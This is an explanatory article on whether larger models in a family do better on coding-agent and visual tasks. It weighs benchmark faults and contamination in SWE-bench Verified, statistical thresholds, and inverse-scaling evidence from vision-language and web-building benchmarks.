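# Model size within a family and performance on software-engineering agent tasks

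## Model families, sizes and the coding tasks they are tested on

AI developers usually release language models in families, which are groups of models that share a name and broadly the same design and training recipe but differ in size. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for instance, has two smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. Larger models generally cost more to run, and customers pay for them because they expect better work. This expectation is sound for many uses but less reliable in software engineering, particularly when a model works as an agent. An agent searches a large body of code for the cause of a fault, changes the code and checks the result over dozens of steps, sometimes starting with little more than a screenshot. On some of these tasks the larger model in a family does clearly better than a smaller one, while on others they score about the same. Occasionally the smaller model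 scores higher, which researchers call inverse scaling.

Comparing models within a family isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different companies. Models from two companies differ in design, training text, later training and details that neither company publishes, and any of these could explain a gap in performance. Models in the same family have most of these in common, but not all. A developer may give the larger model a better vision encoder (the component that converts an image into a form the language model can process), train the smaller model on the larger one's outputs, or fine-tune only one of them on programming (train it further on programming examples). Settings can differ too. Many current models write out reasoning before they act, and the limit on that reasoning may differ between models.

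A model's size is measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token (a word or a piece of one). In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters, the ones used for any one token, roughly determine how much arithmetic each token requires. Alibaba puts both counts in the names of these models, so Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active.

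"Larger" is ambiguous because it can refer to total parameters or to active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model, scores 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, against 76.2% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The dense model has about a fifteenth of the other's total parameters but 1.6 times its active ones. It is also a generation newer and presumably was trained with a better recipe, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about the effect of size by either measure.

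### From a bug report to passing tests

One task in that benchmark comes from Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. A user had complained that Django's login routine queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes both the title of the complaint and the fix that Django's developers adopted.

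The model starts with the report and a copy of Django's code from before the fix. After reading the report, it searches the code, perhaps for the word "authenticate", which appears in many places. It opens the most likely files and decides to edit the `authenticate` method of the `ModelBackend` class in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. It adds two lines that make the method return immediately if the username or password is missing. It can then run Django's existing tests, or write a short script that reproduces the problem, and edit again if something breaks. When the model stops, the benchmark runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these fail on the old code and check that the problem is fixed, while others passed before and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

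Code localisation is naming the file and function to change, and repair is writing the change. The Django case shows why researchers might want to score them separately. The `authenticate` function first checks whether the username has arrived under another label, because some sites log people in by email address, and the developers put their two new lines after that check. At the top of the function, the same lines would be in the right file and function, but they would lock out everyone who logs in by email. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 papers, notes that better localisation tends to increase the number of successful repairs but does not guarantee that any particular repair will succeed.

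Researchers measure repair by the resolve rate, the share of tasks whose tests pass after the model's change. About three quarters of the papers that Jiang and colleagues surveyed report it. For localisation, researchers compare the model's guesses with the places that the developers changed. A common measure is Acc@K, the share of tasks for which every correct file (or function) is among the system's top K guesses. The Django task has one correct file, `backends.py`, so a system earns credit under Acc@1 only if that file is its first guess. If a fix touches three files, Acc@5 requires all three among the first five guesses, and a system that finds two of them scores the same as one that finds none. Only the places that the developers changed count as correct, so a sound repair elsewhere in the code counts as a miss.

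A language model only produces text. An agent framework is the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. Some frameworks take the model through fixed stages, while others let it choose each action. The testing company Vals AI ranks 88 combinations of model and framework on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It mostly uses mini-SWE-agent, a minimal framework whose only tool is a command line. The research group Epoch AI adds two editing tools and reminds the model after each turn how many tokens it has left. Epoch AI reports on its own *SWE-bench Verified* page that a major upgrade of its framework, test environments and token limits in February 2026 improved scores significantly.

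The agent framework can change a score as much as switching models can. In Vals AI's results, GPT-5.5 resolves 82.6% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. A six-point gap between two models in the same family therefore means little unless both ran in the same framework.

### SWE-bench Verified and its faults

SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 tasks drawn from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 open-source Python projects. It includes only changes whose tests gave different results on the old and fixed code. Some of the tasks were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI classifies 455 of the 500 as taking under an hour of work and three as taking more than four hours.

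The review missed many flawed tasks. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the Verified tasks were flawed, and OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found more. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, had at least six engineers review each one, and judged 59.4% of them materially faulty, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Most often, the tests rejected correct work because they required a detail missing from the issue report, such as the name of a new function. Tests can also be too lenient. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites a study in which the tests for 77% of Verified tasks accepted at least one incorrect patch.

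Contamination is a separate problem because the reports and their fixes are public and models have trained on them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the report for certain tasks. Given the Django task's number and part of its title, GPT-5.2 named the file, the function and the two-line change. But it put the two lines at the top of the function, where they would lock out the email users, so it recalled where the bug was better than how to fix it. It is harder to say how common such recall is. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file path up to 76% of the time on benchmark tasks. They also did so up to 53% of the time on outside tasks, so a good part of the apparent recall may be ordinary inference from clues in the report.

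These faults matter most for the highest scores. The best model in Vals AI's results scored 97.0%, passing 485 tasks and failing only 15. It must therefore have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. Newer models may infer the unstated details from the surrounding code, or they may remember them, and the score doesn't show which. Contamination also doesn't necessarily cancel out when comparing models in the same family. They may well have trained on the same leaked fixes, but larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, so if anything contamination probably raises the larger model's score more.

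OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were also broken. Vals AI has archived Verified because scores have saturated, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed". Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which launched a coding model in November, omits it from the results table. Other developers kept using Verified for longer. Alibaba used it to promote Qwen3.6-27B, and Anthropic quoted 95% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026). For the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had screened out tasks that showed signs of memorisation, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). Verified is a poor guide to what the best current models can do, but it still gives some information about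 two models from the same family if both score well below the ceiling and are tested in the same framework.

### How far apart two scores must be

Even a faultless benchmark gives only an estimate, because its tasks are a sample of the repairs that someone might want done, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a resolve rate p on n tasks is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a resolve rate of 72% on 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2 percentage points.

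When two models' scores each have a standard error of about 2 points, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, or about 2.8 points. By convention, two scores are distinguishable at the 95% level if they differ by at least 1.96 times that error, so two independently measured scores near 72% have to be about 5.6 points apart. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, they would have to be more than 12 points apart.

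Many gaps between models in the same family fall below this threshold. Vals AI reports 78.2% for GPT-5.4 and 73.0% for GPT-5.4 Mini, a gap of 5.2 points where the threshold is about 5.3. GPT-5.4 Nano, at 69.8%, is clearly behind the full model. In the Inkling family, the smaller model scores higher, with Inkling Small at 82.2% and Inkling at 77.6%, but this 4.6-point gap is also just under the threshold, which is about 5.0 at those scores. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mini should therefore not be reported as proof that size helps, nor the Inkling gap as inverse scaling. Since models in a family usually attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task can lower the threshold.

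Some benchmarks publish the uncertainty in their scores. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives each score with a range of about six points either way. Fable 5 (65.5%) is clearly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (45.3%), but the three models between 40% and 42% cannot be reliably ranked. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because ranges like these cover only random variation and leave out contamination and the choice of framework. The simple formula also treats tasks as independent, when many of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified come from the same few projects.

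### Scaling laws and long tasks

Much of the expectation that larger models do better rests on scaling laws. Researchers at OpenAI in 2020 and at DeepMind in 2022 trained many language models of different sizes and measured the training loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, on average, in ordinary text. The loss fell smoothly and predictably as the models, the data and the computation grew. DeepMind's version has the form

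L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes. With α at about 0.34, as DeepMind estimated, doubling the parameters cuts the middle term by about a fifth. Computation enters through N and D, since a bigger model or more data takes more of it.

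None of this determines the resolve rate. Loss is an average over all the training text, and very little of that text resembles the work of finding a bug in Django. Developers then train their models further, which can change coding ability a great deal without changing the number of parameters. Grading is also all or nothing, so a small improvement in prediction may change no outcomes or many.

Suppose a task takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. Its chance of finishing the task is then p^n.

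| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |

A small increase in the success rate per step, from 98% to 99%, raises the success rate over 50 steps from 36% to 61%. If a larger model were slightly worse at something it has to do repeatedly, such as writing commands in the format the framework expects, a long task would magnify that difference too.

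The product assumes that every step is necessary, all steps are equally hard, mistakes are independent and no mistake can be undone. Real agents violate all of these assumptions. They run a test, see it fail and try again, which makes success on long tasks more likely than the table suggests. But one early misreading of the report can spoil all the work that follows, however reliable the later steps are. The calculation is useful for seeing why small differences might grow with the length of a task, but it is a poor predictor of scores.

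In Vals AI's breakdown by difficulty, GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.4 Mini by 2 points on tasks of under 15 minutes, 5 points on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and 17 points on tasks of one to four hours. Compounding would produce this pattern, but the check is rough. The one-to-four-hour group has only 42 tasks, so the 17-point lead amounts to seven tasks, and two independent scores would need to be about 21 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. Vals AI also lists GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and gives no setting for Mini, so even a significant gap might not be due to model size.

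## Visual questions on which the larger model does worse

An agent that starts from a screenshot has to read the image before it can look for the faulty code, so a larger model would be at a disadvantage if it read images worse than a smaller model in the same family. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for cases of this in 19 vision-language models with 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. The models come from four families: Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, OpenGVLab's InternVL3.5, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's Molmo 2. Each model answered the same 29,386 questions from eight public benchmarks. Saxena and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes so that differences in how much a model writes before answering would not obscure the effect of size.

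Larger models mostly do better on whole benchmarks. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, Qwen3-VL's score rises with each increase in model size, from 41.6% for the 2B model to 64.2% for the 235B-A22B. The main exception is BLINK, a test of visual perception in which many questions require comparing several images. The 4B version of Molmo 2 scores 63.5% on BLINK, and the 8B version scores 59.3%.

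### Counting the questions that only one model gets right

A benchmark average can hide a reversal on one kind of question, so Saxena and colleagues compared models within each benchmark's own categories, or subtasks. For each subtask and each pair of models from the same family, they calculated

Net = (questions only the smaller model gets right) − (questions only the larger model gets right)

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect Net. A comparison counts as inverse scaling if Net is at least 5 and the subtask has at least 20 questions.

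The strongest case is Jigsaw, a BLINK subtask in which the model sees an image with a corner missing and chooses which of two pieces fits. Of the 150 questions, Qwen3-VL-4B gets 45 right that Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B gets wrong, and the 30B-A3B gets 9 right that the 4B gets wrong, so Net is 36. Both models get another 81 right, which brings the 4B's accuracy to 84% (126 of 150) and the 30B-A3B's to 60% (90 of 150). Guessing would give 50%.

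The 30B-A3B has more total parameters than the dense 4B but only 3 billion active ones, so by active parameters this isn't inverse scaling. But the dense Qwen3-VL-32B is larger by either measure and scores just 62%. Scores in the rest of the family don't decline steadily with size: the 2B scores about 65%, the 8B 71% and the 235B-A22B 71%. The 4B's unusually good performance on this task explains the reversal at least as well as any general weakness in large models.

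### How many of the reversals are real

Saxena and colleagues made 10,434 comparisons and found 375 cases of inverse scaling, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of the comparisons, and by at least five questions in 47.9%.

Some of the 375 cases are bound to be due to luck. Suppose two models are equally good and there are 26 questions that only one of them gets right, a typical number for the weakest cases. Which model gets each of those questions right is then a coin toss, and the smaller model will finish at least five ahead about one time in six. Saxena and colleagues also used the same data to pick out the cases and to test them, which tends to select comparisons in which the smaller model was lucky.

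McNemar's test measures how improbable a result would be if the coin-toss assumption were true. For Jigsaw, the chance of at least 45 out of 54 going to the smaller model is below one in a million. Before any correction, 133 of the 375 cases (35%) pass the usual 5% threshold. But thousands of comparisons will produce many such results by chance, so Saxena and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the findings. After correction, 54 of the 375 cases (14%) remain significant if they are counted as the only tests, and 16 of the 375 (4%) if all 10,434 comparisons are counted.

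The stricter figure is the better one, because the 375 cases came from a search through all the comparisons. The other 359 may still be real, since a subtask with a few dozen questions can rarely produce a result strong enough to pass. By the same test, the larger model is significantly better in 2,478 comparisons, so reversals are rare exceptions to a strong general pattern.

The threshold of five is also low compared with the variation between runs. When Saxena and colleagues repeated some of the strongest comparisons on different hardware, with the same questions and settings, Net changed by up to 11. The Jigsaw result fell from 36 to 25, which is still a clear reversal. But 183 of the 375 cases have a Net between 5 and 7, and many of them could easily fall below the threshold in a second run.

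### Other differences between the models

Excluding mixture-of-experts models barely changes how often the larger model does worse. It reduces the number of such cases from 375 to 193, but it also removes about half of the comparisons. The exclusion tests whether the reversals have more to do with that design than with size, since mixture-of-experts models are often the larger model in these cases.

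| Comparisons included | Number | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,434 | 375 | 3.6% |
| Dense models only | 5,550 | 193 | 3.5% |
| Larger model has at least twice the total parameters | 9,768 | 326 | 3.3% |
| Larger model has at least twice the active parameters | 8,214 | 239 | 2.9% |
| Smallest against largest, in families of three or more | 666 | 9 | 1.4% |

Reversals are rarer when the gap in size is wide. The 1B version of InternVL3.5 doesn't beat the 241B-A28B by five or more questions on any eligible subtask. There is therefore more reason to test both models when choosing between neighbouring sizes than between the smallest and the largest.

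The vision encoder can differ too. Qwen3-VL's 2B and 4B models have a smaller encoder than the rest of the family, so the Jigsaw comparison changes both the encoder and the language model. The encoder probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the 2B has the same type of encoder as the 4B and does much worse. Molmo 2's two models use the same encoder configuration, and the 4B still beats the 8B on Jigsaw by 79.3% to 58.7%. In 271 of the study's 375 cases, the two models have the same class of encoder.

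Saxena and colleagues also point out that 13 subtasks produced reversals in at least three of the four families. This is some evidence that the tasks are responsible, but it is weaker than it sounds because one pair of models with a Net of 5 is enough for a family to count, and InternVL3.5 alone has 28 pairs. For one of the 13 subtasks, recognising emotions, no pair in any family has a Net above 6. Jigsaw is more convincing because the reversals in Qwen3-VL and Molmo 2 are both large.

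### Larger models that score below chance

In several of the strongest cases, the smaller model does no better than guessing. One BLINK subtask, Multi-view Reasoning, shows two frames from a video and asks whether the camera is moving left or right. In the repeat run, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B both scored 51.9%, about chance, while Qwen3-VL-32B scored 24.1%. Guessing would almost never produce a score that low on 133 questions. The 32B model probably detects the movement but gets its direction backwards, perhaps by confusing the movement of objects across the frame with that of the camera. A preference for one answer letter can't explain the result, because the score was still only 28.6% when Saxena and colleagues swapped the options.

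InternVL3.5 shows a similar pattern on Forensic Detection. In the repeat run, the 2B model scored 23.5%, roughly the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the 30B-A3B model scored 2.3%. These two subtasks account for five of the ten largest reversals in the study, and the smaller model shows no skill in any of the five.

A consistent mistake can still do more harm than a guess. An agent that always confused left with right would move a misplaced button the wrong way every time. But such a mistake may also be easier to correct than a failure to perceive the movement, because the prompt could, for instance, state the convention. Jigsaw is a different kind of failure, since the smaller models score around 80% on it and can clearly do the task.

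### Reasoning and the length of answers

Most coding agents reason before they act, so it matters whether the reversals persist when models reason. Saxena and colleagues retested both models in all 375 cases, telling them to think step by step. The smaller model was still ahead by at least five questions in 96 cases, and the larger model was now ahead by at least five in 101. In the remaining 178, neither model led by that much. On average, the larger models gained 5.2 percentage points and the smaller ones lost 3.9.

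Some of this change would have happened in any second run, because the cases were the most extreme results of the first. But the change differed between benchmarks, with 42% of the cases persisting on BLINK and only 8% on the main MMMU test. Saxena and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps more with working out the answer than with getting information from the image, though they haven't tested this directly. If they are right, a model that misreads a screenshot won't necessarily correct the error by reasoning for longer.

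*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) attributes cases where larger models do worse on text-only questions to those models writing too much. Hakim tested 31 models from several developers on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion. Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to be brief. The instruction raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' from 84.4% to 81.3%, so the gap shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8.

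The effect depended on the type of problem. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the large models went from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 ahead, and on science and technology questions they went from 27.3 behind to 15.9 ahead. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap grew slightly, from 23.5 points to 24.3.

Since Hakim changed only the prompt, the experiment is good evidence that prompts can create or remove a reversal. It is weaker evidence that long answers make the reasoning worse, because some of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to score. For multiple-choice questions, the original prompt contained just the question and the word "Answer", while the brief version also told the model to reply with a letter. The scoring program looked for a letter and marked unclear answers wrong, and a 512-token limit could cut off a long answer before its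 conclusion. Hakim also acknowledges choosing the large models partly because they tended to overthink, so the average effect across large models is probably smaller.

Long answers are unlikely to explain most of the cases where larger models did worse on visual questions. Saxena and colleagues asked for only a letter on most multiple-choice questions, and the larger models improved when longer answers were invited. Hakim's result still matters for comparisons within a family, because a single prompt or token limit may suit one model size better than another.

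### Errors that neither size nor resolution removes

Many errors don't reverse with size but simply remain. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 models from the InternVL and Qwen families on four benchmarks of high-resolution images. They varied the size of the language model from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and also the resolution of the images. Higher resolution usually gives the model more visual tokens, the pieces of the image that it processes alongside the words of the question. To describe the results, they adapted DeepMind's scaling law, with the share of questions answered wrongly in place of the training loss and the number of visual tokens, R, in place of the training tokens:

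L = E + A/N^α + B/R^β

N now counts only the language model's parameters, and E is the error that would remain at any scale.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at individual questions. For each question and each series of models, they averaged accuracy over every combination of model size and resolution, and divided the results into three groups:

| Group | Average accuracy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Above 90% | 20.0% |
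| Scaling-bound | 20% to 90% | 49.4% |
| Ceiling-bound | Below 20% | 30.7% |

Size and resolution help most on the scaling-bound questions. The probability that models assigned to the correct answer rose by 24 percentage points on these questions, and by 1.4 points on the ceiling-bound ones, from the quarter of settings with the least computation to the quarter with the most.

Larger models may still do better on some of the 30.7% of questions classed as "ceiling-bound", because the definition uses average accuracy. In 32% of ceiling-bound cases, the probability of the correct answer rose by more than 5 points with more computation, and in 28% it fell by more than 5. When Zhao and colleagues required both a low probability at the highest settings and very little change as computation increased, only 8% to 10% of cases qualified. That is a better estimate of how many errors neither a larger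 model nor higher resolution fixes, at least within the range they tested.

Image resolution can greatly change the same model's accuracy. On V* Bench, which asks about tiny details in crowded scenes, going from the fewest visual tokens to the most raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 42 points and InternVL3.5-8B's by 30. The lowest setting for the Qwen model was just 64 tokens, so the gain in ordinary use would be smaller. A screenshot of a whole web page is also full of small details, so a comparison of two models from the same family could easily mislead if they received it at different resolutions.

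### The skills that a screenshot of a fault requires

Some software-repair benchmarks include screenshots of the running program, according to *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of AI systems that combine code and images. To use a screenshot, a model has to read its text, such as labels and error messages. It may also have to find the element that looks wrong, or compare the screenshot with a picture of how the page should look.

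Of these skills, reading text seems to be the one where a larger model is least likely to do worse. Only three of the 375 cases involve reading text in images and two involve understanding documents, all in InternVL3.5. One more involves navigating a graphical interface, where Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B beats the 32B by 14 questions to 9. All six have a Net of 7 or less, and no case with a Net that low survived the correction for multiple tests. The estimates by Zhao and colleagues are consistent with this, with a remaining error of about 0.1% for reading text and 4% for questions about documents, charts and slides.

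Larger models are more likely to do worse at locating objects and comparing images. On BLINK's Object Localization subtask, the larger model did worse in three of the four families, and Qwen3-VL-4B beat the 30B-A3B by 18 points. In a 60-question test of matching across images, only InternVL3.5-14B was right on 21 questions, and only the 30B-A3B was right on 2. In both comparisons, though, the model with more total parameters has fewer active ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate the remaining error at 21% for spatial relations and 43% for recognising attributes such as colour. The attribute estimate comes entirely from aerial, driving, indoor, outdoor and people scenes, so it may be a poor guide to how well models notice a button in the wrong colour on a web page.

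No model in these experiments had to search a codebase, use tools or repair anything. The closest tasks are in *MMT-Bench* (2024), one of the eight benchmarks Saxena and colleagues used, and involve turning sketches and screenshots into code. Those tasks are multiple-choice, and none of the 375 reversals comes from them. An agent can also recover from mistakes in ways these models could not. For example, if it misreads a label, it can search the code for the text, find nothing and look at the image again.

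## Building and correcting web pages from images

A model that builds a web page has to read an image correctly, write code that runs, and keep that code working as the requests change. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on this kind of work in *FRONTALK*.

FronTalk consists of 100 conversations, each with ten requests about one website. GPT-4o plays the user and adapts each planned request to the page that the model being tested has built so far. In one conversation, the user asks for a personal blog with a comment section, then a "Like" button on every comment, then a rotating display of featured posts, and so on. The requests are text in one version of the test and images in the other. To make an image, GPT-4o sketches a layout or marks up a screenshot of the current page with boxes and short notes.

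A page can look right and still not work. *Beyond NL2Code* cites a benchmark on which pages scored 64% for appearance and only 24% for interactive function. FronTalk therefore uses an agent, also based on GPT-4o, to operate the finished page. One test for the blog requires the "Like" counter to rise by one after a click. The agent receives a screenshot with a number on each usable element, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, looks at the result and repeats this until it can decide whether the test passes. It can also crop the same element from two screenshots and compare them to check details such as a button that changes colour under the mouse pointer.

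The pass rate is the share of 3,676 such tests that the final page passes. The agent agreed with human graders on about 80% of a sample of 218 tests. That is a lot of error, but if it affects two models equally, it shrinks the gap between them rather than creating one.

Wu and colleagues also report usability and forgetting. A simulated newcomer tries out the page and a reference page made by GPT-4o, and a language model judges which was easier to use. The usability score is the page's share of wins, so 50% is a tie. The forgetting rate compares the number of tests that passed immediately after each of the first nine requests with the number that the final page passes. A rate of 30% means the page lost 30% of its earlier passes.

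### Qwen2.5-VL at three sizes

FronTalk includes three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, all dense models. All figures are percentages.

| Requests | Measure | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one text prompt | Pass rate | 24.5 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| | Usability | 19.5 | 38.0 | 33.8 |
| Ten turns, as text | Pass rate | 23.7 | 33.2 | 52.8 |
| | Usability | 26.8 | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| | Forgetting rate (lower is better) | 28.2 | 46.9 | 17.8 |
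| Ten turns, as images | Pass rate | 16.1 | 36.9 | 44.6 |
| | Usability | 17.0 | 36.5 | 37.3 |
| | Forgetting rate (lower is better) | 39.3 | 25.7 | 15.4 |

When the model gets all ten requests in one prompt, the pass rate rises by 20 points from 7B to 32B and then stops rising. This plateau applies to writing a page from a long written specification, with no images, feedback or earlier code to preserve. In the conversations FronTalk was designed for, the 72B model has the highest pass rate whether the requests are text or images.

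The 32B's lead of 1.5 points on the single prompt is too small to count as inverse scaling. Each website has about 37 of the 3,676 tests, so the tests aren't independent. To be distinguishable, two pass rates would have to differ by about 2.3 points if the tests were independent, and by about 14 points if all the tests for a website passed or failed together. The true threshold is somewhere in between. The gain from 7B to 32B on the single prompt exceeds even the higher threshold, as does the 72B's lead of 19.6 points over the 32B with text requests. The 72B's lead of 7.7 points with images is less certain because it falls between the two thresholds.

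Training could also explain the plateau. If Alibaba fine-tuned the 32B later than the 72B, or differently, that might have made up for its smaller size on the single prompt. FronTalk's scores can't separate the effects of training and size. The 7B also seems unusually weak at this work for its size. Ovis2.5, a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model from a different Alibaba team, scores 51.5% on the single prompt, above all three Qwen2.5-VL models. So the jump from 7B to 32B probably overstates the benefit of the extra parameters.

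### Breaking earlier features

Much of the 72B's advantage in conversation comes from breaking fewer of the features it has already built. A rough calculation shows how much. Let P be the final pass rate, F the forgetting rate and Q the pass rate immediately after each request. If every request has the same number of tests and the same Q, then

P = Q × (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − F))

because the model has no chance to break what it built for the tenth request. Solving for Q gives:

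| Pass rate right after each request (estimate) | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 32% | 57% | 63% |
| Images | 25% | 48% | 52% |

With text, the 72B's lead over the 32B shrinks from almost 20 points to less than 6. The 32B can build most of what the 72B can, but it loses nearly half of it by the end of the conversation. This is the worst forgetting rate of the 20 models.

By the same estimate, all three models do worse with images than with text right after each request, by roughly 7, 9 and 11 points from smallest to largest. Final pass rates are also lower with images for the 7B, by 7.6 points, and the 72B, by 8.2. The 32B's final pass rate is 3.7 points higher with images, but only because it forgets much less than with text, for reasons that aren't clear.

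Preserving old features may make it harder to add new ones, so Q is not the score a model would get if it never forgot anything. Wu and colleagues tried AceCoder, a method in which an agent checks each draft against all the requests so far and the model then rewrites the page. With text requests, this cut the 7B's forgetting to about zero but raised its pass rate only from 23.7% to 25.4%. The 72B's pass rate rose from 52.8% to 58.7%. Wu and colleagues didn't try AceCoder on the 32B, which had the most to gain.

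Some of the loss with images comes from the simulated user's incomplete drawings. In a sample that people checked, GPT-4o's drawings conveyed only 76% of the requirements in the tests, compared with 98% for its text. When Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for the drawings, the figure rose to 95% and the 7B model's pass rate rose from 16.1% to 20.4%. They didn't repeat this for the two larger models, so the measured loss with images is probably overstated for them too.

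Wu and colleagues examined 608 tests that GPT-4o or the 72B model failed when given images but passed when given text. Most often, the model had copied the drawn layout without making it work, for example by adding navigation arrows that did nothing. Misreading an ambiguous mark was the least common of the three types of error. The remaining errors therefore mostly don't resemble the reversals on visual questions.

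### Other families in FronTalk

The 72B's large lead in conversation doesn't appear in the other families in FronTalk. All of these except Gemma 3 are text-only, so only the text versions of the test apply to every family.

| Family | Sizes | One prompt | Ten turns, as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12B → 27B | 47.1 → 36.7 | 43.8 → 37.2 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B → 120B | 64.3 → 68.0 | 61.6 → 57.9 |
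| Qwen3 | 8B → 235B-A22B | 54.3 → 62.9 | 59.9 → 59.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30B-A3B → 480B-A35B | 54.1 → 67.0 | 61.0 → 62.5 |

In the three text-only families, the larger model leads by 4 to 13 points on the single prompt, but the lead disappears or nearly disappears in conversation. Qwen2.5-VL shows the opposite pattern from 32B to 72B. Gemma 3 may show inverse scaling, since the 12B beats the 27B by 10.4 points on the single prompt and 6.6 in conversation, though the 27B leads by 5.1 points when the requests are images. The larger model also forgets more in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3-Coder, so size alone doesn't seem to explain why the 72B resists forgetting.

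### Agents that have to run what they build

In FronTalk the model only has to write the page, but *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also requires a script to start the site. It gave models an agent framework and had them build websites from images of the finished design. On 100 static pages in the Claude Code framework, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11.9 out of 100 and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.9. The 8B model's pages started 46% of the time and the 32B model's 3%. In a second framework, OpenHands, the start rates were 51% and 4%, but neither model scored above 0.1. Both scored zero on the harder levels.

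This reversal is far too large to be chance, but it is mostly a difference in how often the models' pages started. One repeated mistake in the startup script would be enough to cause it. The few times the 32B's page started in Claude Code, its quality was apparently no worse than the 8B's.

Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their models, but Claude Opus and Gemini Pro are presumably larger than Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.5 leads Sonnet 4.5 by 6 points on static pages, 11 on interactive sites and 28 on complete websites with a working back end. The 28-point gap is convincing even with only 27 tasks. Opus's growing lead fits the idea that small advantages compound over long tasks, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Flash doesn't grow (8, 3 and 5 points). In Claude Code, Flash beats Pro on interactive sites, 20.5 to 14.0.

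### Generation, editing and repair compared

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DesignBench*, scored three kinds of work separately. There are 430 generation tasks, in which the model reproduces a page from a screenshot, 359 editing tasks, in which it makes a change that a user has asked for, and 111 repair tasks. For a repair, the model receives the code and a screenshot of a page with a display fault, such as overlapping text, and has to find the fault and fix it. The pages use either plain HTML or one of three popular programming frameworks, React, Vue and Angular. These are the averages over all four:

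| Family | Sizes | Generation: visual similarity (0–1) | Editing: GPT-4o's score (0–10) | Repair: GPT-4o's score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 11B → 90B | 0.52 → 0.60 | 4.9 → 6.4 | 3.8 → 4.8 |
| Pixtral | 12B → 124B | 0.64 → 0.72 | 7.8 → 8.5 | 5.9 → 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B → 72B | 0.24 → 0.68 | 3.0 → 8.2 | 1.3 → 6.3 |

The larger model in each family scores higher in every comparison in this table. Within each family, the gains in editing and repair are similar. The gains from size vary far more between families than between tasks.

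When models generate pages from images, much of the benefit of larger size comes from writing code that compiles. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's code compiles only 7% to 13% of the time in React, Vue and Angular, while the 72B's compiles 63% to 95%. In plain HTML, where compiling isn't an obstacle, the 7B scores 0.74 on visual similarity and the 72B scores 0.76. The gaps in the other two families are also small (0.01 and 0.04). However, visual similarity is a coarse measure and may miss improvements in detail.

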